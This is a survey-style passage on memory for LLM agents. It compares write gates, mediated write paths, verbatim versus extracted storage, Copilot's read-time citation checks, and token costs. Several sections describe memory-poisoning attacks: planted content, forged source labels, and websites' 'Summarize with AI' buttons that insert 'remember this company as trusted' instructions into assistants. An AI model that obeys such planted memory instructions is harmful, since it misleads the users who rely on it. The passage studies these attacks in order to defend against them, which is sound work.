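Some systems store an untrusted claim without treating it as established. Pandey (2026), in *Before It Persists*, describes SAGE-Mem, which is unrelated to the novelty gate SAGE. SAGE-Mem first stores an observation as evidence and promotes it to a belief only if the support is sufficient, comes from independent sources and conflicts with nothing else. A single website's claim about a museum's opening hours would remain evidence until another source confirmed it.

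On a version of LoCoMo with planted content, SAGE-Mem admitted 0.4% of that content, whereas a system that filtered only at retrieval admitted all of it. The completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 65.5% to 41.8%. The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives slightly different completion rates, 64.2% and 46.0%, but the drop is large in both sets of figures. Another baseline, RSum, had almost the same results as SAGE-Mem, so the test doesn't establish that separating evidence from belief caused the difference.

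*MemTX* (2026) similarly distinguishes storing a claim from accepting it as a belief: "A memory write is not a belief commit". A stored claim passes through several stages, and the agent can take irreversible actions based only on claims that have reached a sufficiently mature stage.

### Taking write access away from the agent

A gate has little value if the agent can write to the store without going through it. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* presents Mediated Write-Path, in which the agent has no credentials for writing to its memory. The agent can only submit candidates to a separate gate, and only the gate can save them. The system also keeps rejected candidates out of the agent's next reasoning step, because a claim can influence the agent without being stored.

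In 150 attack trials with accurate source labels, no rejected candidate left a trace in the store. A comparison system saved each candidate first and deleted it if the gate rejected it. It ended up with the same records, but rejected candidates were briefly visible before deletion.

Controlling writes to memory doesn't make the gate better at detecting harmful items. Mediated Write-Path admitted every harmful test item that had an acceptable source and no suspicious keywords. Its protection also depends on correct labels. With 20% of labels wrong at random, it still blocked at least 86.7% of the attacks whose detection relied on labels, but this protection collapsed when an attacker forged the labels of the harmful items.

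### Forged labels and borrowed trust

Missing labels are easier to handle than forged ones, because a system can treat an unknown source as untrusted. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source records, their system allowed no unauthorized actions, although the success rate for legitimate actions dropped to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, the system allowed 8.8% of the unauthorized actions.

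An outsider may not need to forge anything if the content arrives through a trusted channel. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to influence assistants' memories. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses, not criminal groups, in fields including health and finance.

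Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and did not report how many attempts succeeded. The method exposes a weakness in labels based on the channel, because the assistant receives the text as a message from the user. A gate that trusts user messages would give the company's claim the highest rating. Motwani's enforcement rules would not catch it either, since they also assume that the user's channel is trustworthy. The runtime would need to record that a link supplied the text, and ask the user to confirm the memory before storing it as the user's own statement.

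## Filtering at write time compared with keeping everything

Extraction and consolidation remove details such as who said something and how sure they were. An agent could keep these details by saving every message as written and selecting what is relevant only when it searches its memory to answer a question.

There are good reasons to keep everything. If a gate permanently rejects a fact, the agent can't retrieve it for any later question, and the gate has to act before those questions are known. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, call this kind of processing "a bet placed before the question is known". Text also takes up little space. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes a memory service at the social network RedNote with 400 million users. The median write is about 1.2 kilobytes, and a user at the 90th percentile has only 34 memories, roughly 40 kilobytes.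 Even a full conversation history of 100,000 tokens is only about half a megabyte of text.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, takes the opposite view. It calls storing everything verbatim "almost always wrong", because greetings, small talk and repeated confirmations interfere with search. Most experiments on long conversations don't support this claim.

### Three ways of writing and three ways of retrieving

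In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (March 2026), Yuan, Su and Yao stored the LoCoMo conversations in three forms: raw chunks of three turns, facts extracted in the style of Mem0, and one summary per session. They searched each store by cosine similarity, by BM25 (which ranks texts by the words they share with the question), and by pooling both sets of results and having a language model choose the best. GPT-5 mini then answered 1,540 questions using the top five results.

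| Stored form | Cosine | BM25 | Both, with model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Yuan and colleagues report that the retrieval method changed accuracy by 14–23 points and the write strategy by only 3–8. Their table gives different ranges, about 11–28 points for retrieval and 8–13 for writing, but retrieval still has the larger effect. Raw chunks gave higher accuracy than extracted facts with every search method, although storing the chunks took no language-model calls.

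The large effect of retrieval comes mostly from BM25's poor results. Moving from cosine similarity to the combined search gained only 3–5 points, while the best and worst stored forms differed by 7.8 points with either method. A developer who already searches by embedding might therefore gain as much from keeping the original text as from improving the search.

Yuan and colleagues also attribute most wrong answers to retrieval. However, they count a fact missing from the store as a retrieval failure, so their result doesn't show how often the error arose when the memory was written.

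### What extraction loses

Five raw chunks usually contain more text than five extracted facts, which could explain part of their advantage. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, tested this by changing only the stored form. On the harder LoCoMo questions, accuracy was 43.9% with verbatim chunks and 28.0% with extracted facts. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with histories of about 115,000 tokens, it was 67.4% with chunks and 45.4% with facts. Giving the model up to 60 facts instead of 15, so that it had about as much text as with chunks, raised the LoCoMo score by only 1.2 points.

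Some of this loss resembles a gate wrongly rejecting information. Of 58 questions that the system answered correctly with chunks but not with facts, 29% needed information that appeared nowhere in the extracted store. Extraction did much better on an artificial test in which every planted fact fitted one of the extractor's categories, passing 81% of questions that combined several facts, compared with about 25% for chunks.

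*Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) measured how many of the words in the reference answers still appeared in the stored text. Extracted facts lost 14.5% more than the original dialogue did. In one case, the extractor left out the word "trans", which the answer needed. This measure counts a good paraphrase as a loss, so the fall in correct answers in An's test is stronger evidence of harm. But Sun and colleagues also found that the relevant evidence was easier to locate among short extracted facts than in the full conversation.

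Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, give an example of a lost detail. One test question was how many days had passed between a user's visits to two New York museums. The system retrieved the memory "Interested in art-themed day trips", which had no dates. An extractor looking for lasting preferences could easily treat the dates as unimportant.

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, June 2026) compares 12 memory systems, changing one component at a time. Its results also favor keeping more at write time. LightMem's word-overlap F1 on LoCoMo was 38.9 when it stored users' messages verbatim and 15.6 when it stored summaries. MemOS scored 40.8 with broad extraction and 5.0 with more selective extraction. The drop is large enough that something else may have gone wrong in the selective version. On LongMemEval, the selective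 version did slightly better.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared plain search over raw history with 12 memory systems. The plain search came first in six of seven settings, though its lead was sometimes as small as 0.13 points. Replacing the raw chunks in its index with extracted facts lowered its score on one benchmark from 48.3 to 28.7. The loss was greatest on tasks where the model had to learn from examples in the history, probably because extraction broke up the examples.

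Keeping everything leaves more work for the model that answers. Bao and colleagues gave models all the evidence for questions in which one change affected other facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.3% correctly, while GPT-4o mini answered 1.8% correctly. A store that tracks current facts can also help. On LongMemEval questions about updated facts, Zhou and colleagues found that Zep's graph of dated facts scored 44.4, compared with 20.0 for ordinary embedding search.

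### Tests with few false statements

These results are weak evidence about stores full of falsehoods. Most of what the speakers say in LoCoMo is treated as true, so a gate that rejects false statements has almost nothing to reject, while every useful detail it drops can lead to a wrong answer. Zhang and Li had to add false statements to LoCoMo to test their gate on it. When Zahn and Chana added many distractors, their write gate did better than both storing everything and filtering at read time, although the gate relied on constructed labels.

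Keeping everything has a drawback even in ordinary conversation. LoCoMo includes 446 questions that can't be answered from the conversation. An's system correctly declined to answer 15.0% of them when it used extracted facts, but only 6.5% when it used verbatim chunks. The chunks more often contained a related detail, which the model then gave as the answer.

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) shows how the amount of noise can change the comparison. Its system, TraceRetain, selects which memories to evict from a full store, so the paper tests retention instead of admission. TraceRetain scores each memory on features such as whether the attempt succeeded, how often the agent has used the memory and how much it repeats other memories.

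An agent running on GPT-5 mini worked through 100 household tasks in ALFWorld and saved a record of each attempt. In the noisy version, Reddy followed each real record with three records of failed attempts at the same task, so 75% of writes were distractors. The last two columns show the share of the top five search results that were relevant.

| Policy | Tasks solved, clean | Tasks solved, noisy | Relevant results, clean | Relevant results, noisy |
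|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86% | 88% | n/a | n/a |
| Keep everything | 97.5% | 95% | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Keep the latest 50 | 96% | 94% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, 50 memories | 96% | 97% | 16.9% | 16.6% |

Agents solved almost the same number of clean tasks under all three memory policies. With distractors added, the policies differed clearly in what the search returned, but still hardly at all in tasks solved. In a single run, TraceRetain led to two more solved tasks than keeping everything. Keeping the latest 50 records did worse because only about 12 of them were real records rather than distractors.

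Reddy acknowledges that the distractors suited TraceRetain because they were all failed attempts and the system had access to which attempts had failed. This is similar to the problem with constructed labels, although the ALFWorld environment does report success or failure. The test shows that selection can matter more in a noisy store, but it doesn't measure how noisy the stores of working agents are.

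### Keeping the record and gating the facts

An agent can keep the original record and still control what it treats as fact. *BetaMem* (2026) describes a memory system for embodied agents, such as robots, that checks each proposed memory before accepting it but keeps the source data available for inspection. If the checks wrongly reject a memory, the agent can still look for the information in the source data.

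TriMem, a system by Sun and colleagues, searches short extracted facts, which are easier to search than the original dialogue. Each fact has an identifier that points to the dialogue it came from, so when TriMem finds a relevant fact, it also gives the model the original passage. In a simpler version, An put facts and verbatim chunks in the same index. This version answered 42.5% of the LoCoMo questions correctly, not significantly different from the 43.9% with chunks alone.

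A full record helps the agent only if the agent can search it. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a system that keeps full conversation logs but retrieves only from the facts it extracted. A developer could run a better extractor on the logs later, but until then the agent can't use anything the first extractor missed.

An agent that can search the full record can also retrieve what the gate rejected. If the gate rejects a website's false claim about the maximum dose of a drug, the agent may still find the claim in its log. The runtime would need to keep the log's source labels and stop the agent from acting on unverified passages. Some information shouldn't stay in the record at all, such as the government ID numbers that Claude refuses to store in its memory.

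### Checking a citation when the agent reads a memory

Another option is to store a claim with a pointer to its evidence and check the evidence each time the claim comes up. GitHub uses this method in Copilot, its programming assistant. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) gives the example of an agent that notices the same version number in three files. The agent stores the fact that the three numbers must match, the file and line number of each, and why the match matters.

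When a later session retrieves this memory, the agent opens the cited lines before relying on it. If the code contradicts the memory, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited code still supports the memory and the memory is useful, the agent can store it again with a new date. GitHub considered a separate service to remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and delete outdated facts. It decided against this because of the engineering work and model costs, and because the agent would still have had to check for changes at read time.

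Copilot still does some filtering before it stores a memory. The agent is supposed to store only facts likely to affect future work, and only activity by people with write access to a project can create memories about it. But these rules still let in facts from proposed changes that the project never adopted. According to GitHub's documentation, the later check keeps such a fact from affecting Copilot unless the current code supports it. Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days.

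To test the citation check, GitHub planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but gives no counts. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. This shows that the memory was useful, but not how much the check contributed, because the trial didn't test memory without the check.

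The method suits code because the cited file is usually the best authority on what the code does. Other memories are harder to check this way. A web page cited for a museum's opening hours may itself be wrong, and Copilot relies on the model's judgment for a user's preferences. Liu and Zhao's audit showed that a strict citation check could also reject many valid memories from conversations.

### Comparing costs by writes and reads

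Extraction uses more tokens when the agent writes to memory and fewer when it reads, so whether it saves tokens overall depends on the number of questions. If extraction uses *W* extra tokens at write time and saves *s* tokens per question, it breaks even after *W*/*s* questions.

In *MoM* (2026), extraction uses about 157,000 tokens for histories that average 47.5 sessions. Each question then takes about 700 tokens of memory, compared with 3,000 for retrieved conversation turns and 106,000 for the full history. Extraction saves 2,300 tokens per question compared with retrieving turns, so the savings offset the tokens used for extraction after 157,000/2,300 ≈ 68 questions, or about 1.4 per session. The table gives the total tokens for writing and reading.

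| Questions asked | Extracted facts | Retrieved turns | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164,000 | 30,000 | 1,060,000 |
| 70 | 206,000 | 210,000 | 7,420,000 |
| 200 | 297,000 | 600,000 | 21,200,000 |

Providers often charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, which makes resending the full history cheaper and can shift the break-even point. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found that, with a 90% discount, using extracted facts became cheaper than resending a history of about 100,000 tokens only at the tenth question. The extracted facts also led to fewer correct answers on LongMemEval, 49.0% compared with 82.4% for the full history.

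In An's LoCoMo test, using extracted facts instead of verbatim chunks made each question about 40% cheaper, but more of the answers were wrong. The cost per 1,000 correct answers was therefore only slightly lower, at $11.90 with extracted facts compared with $12.50 with verbatim chunks.

Extraction also takes time. Bao and colleagues fed a conversation of nearly a million tokens into six systems. The raw store was ready in 20 minutes, while the other five took between 3 and 27 hours.

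A write gate checks each candidate memory once, while a read-time filter checks every memory that a search returns. *RedMem-Store* reports an average of 2.28 reads per write. If each read returned five memories, a read-time filter would make 11.4 checks (2.28 × 5) for each check a write gate made.

Read-time checking can require fewer checks than write-time checking if most memories are never retrieved. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that, of 3,262 memories stored by game-playing agents, the system automatically retrieved only 632. If the system checked each memory when it was first retrieved and saved the result, it would need 632 checks instead of 3,262, plus one for each memory that the agents found only by searching. Copilot can't reuse an old result this way because the code may have changed since the last check.
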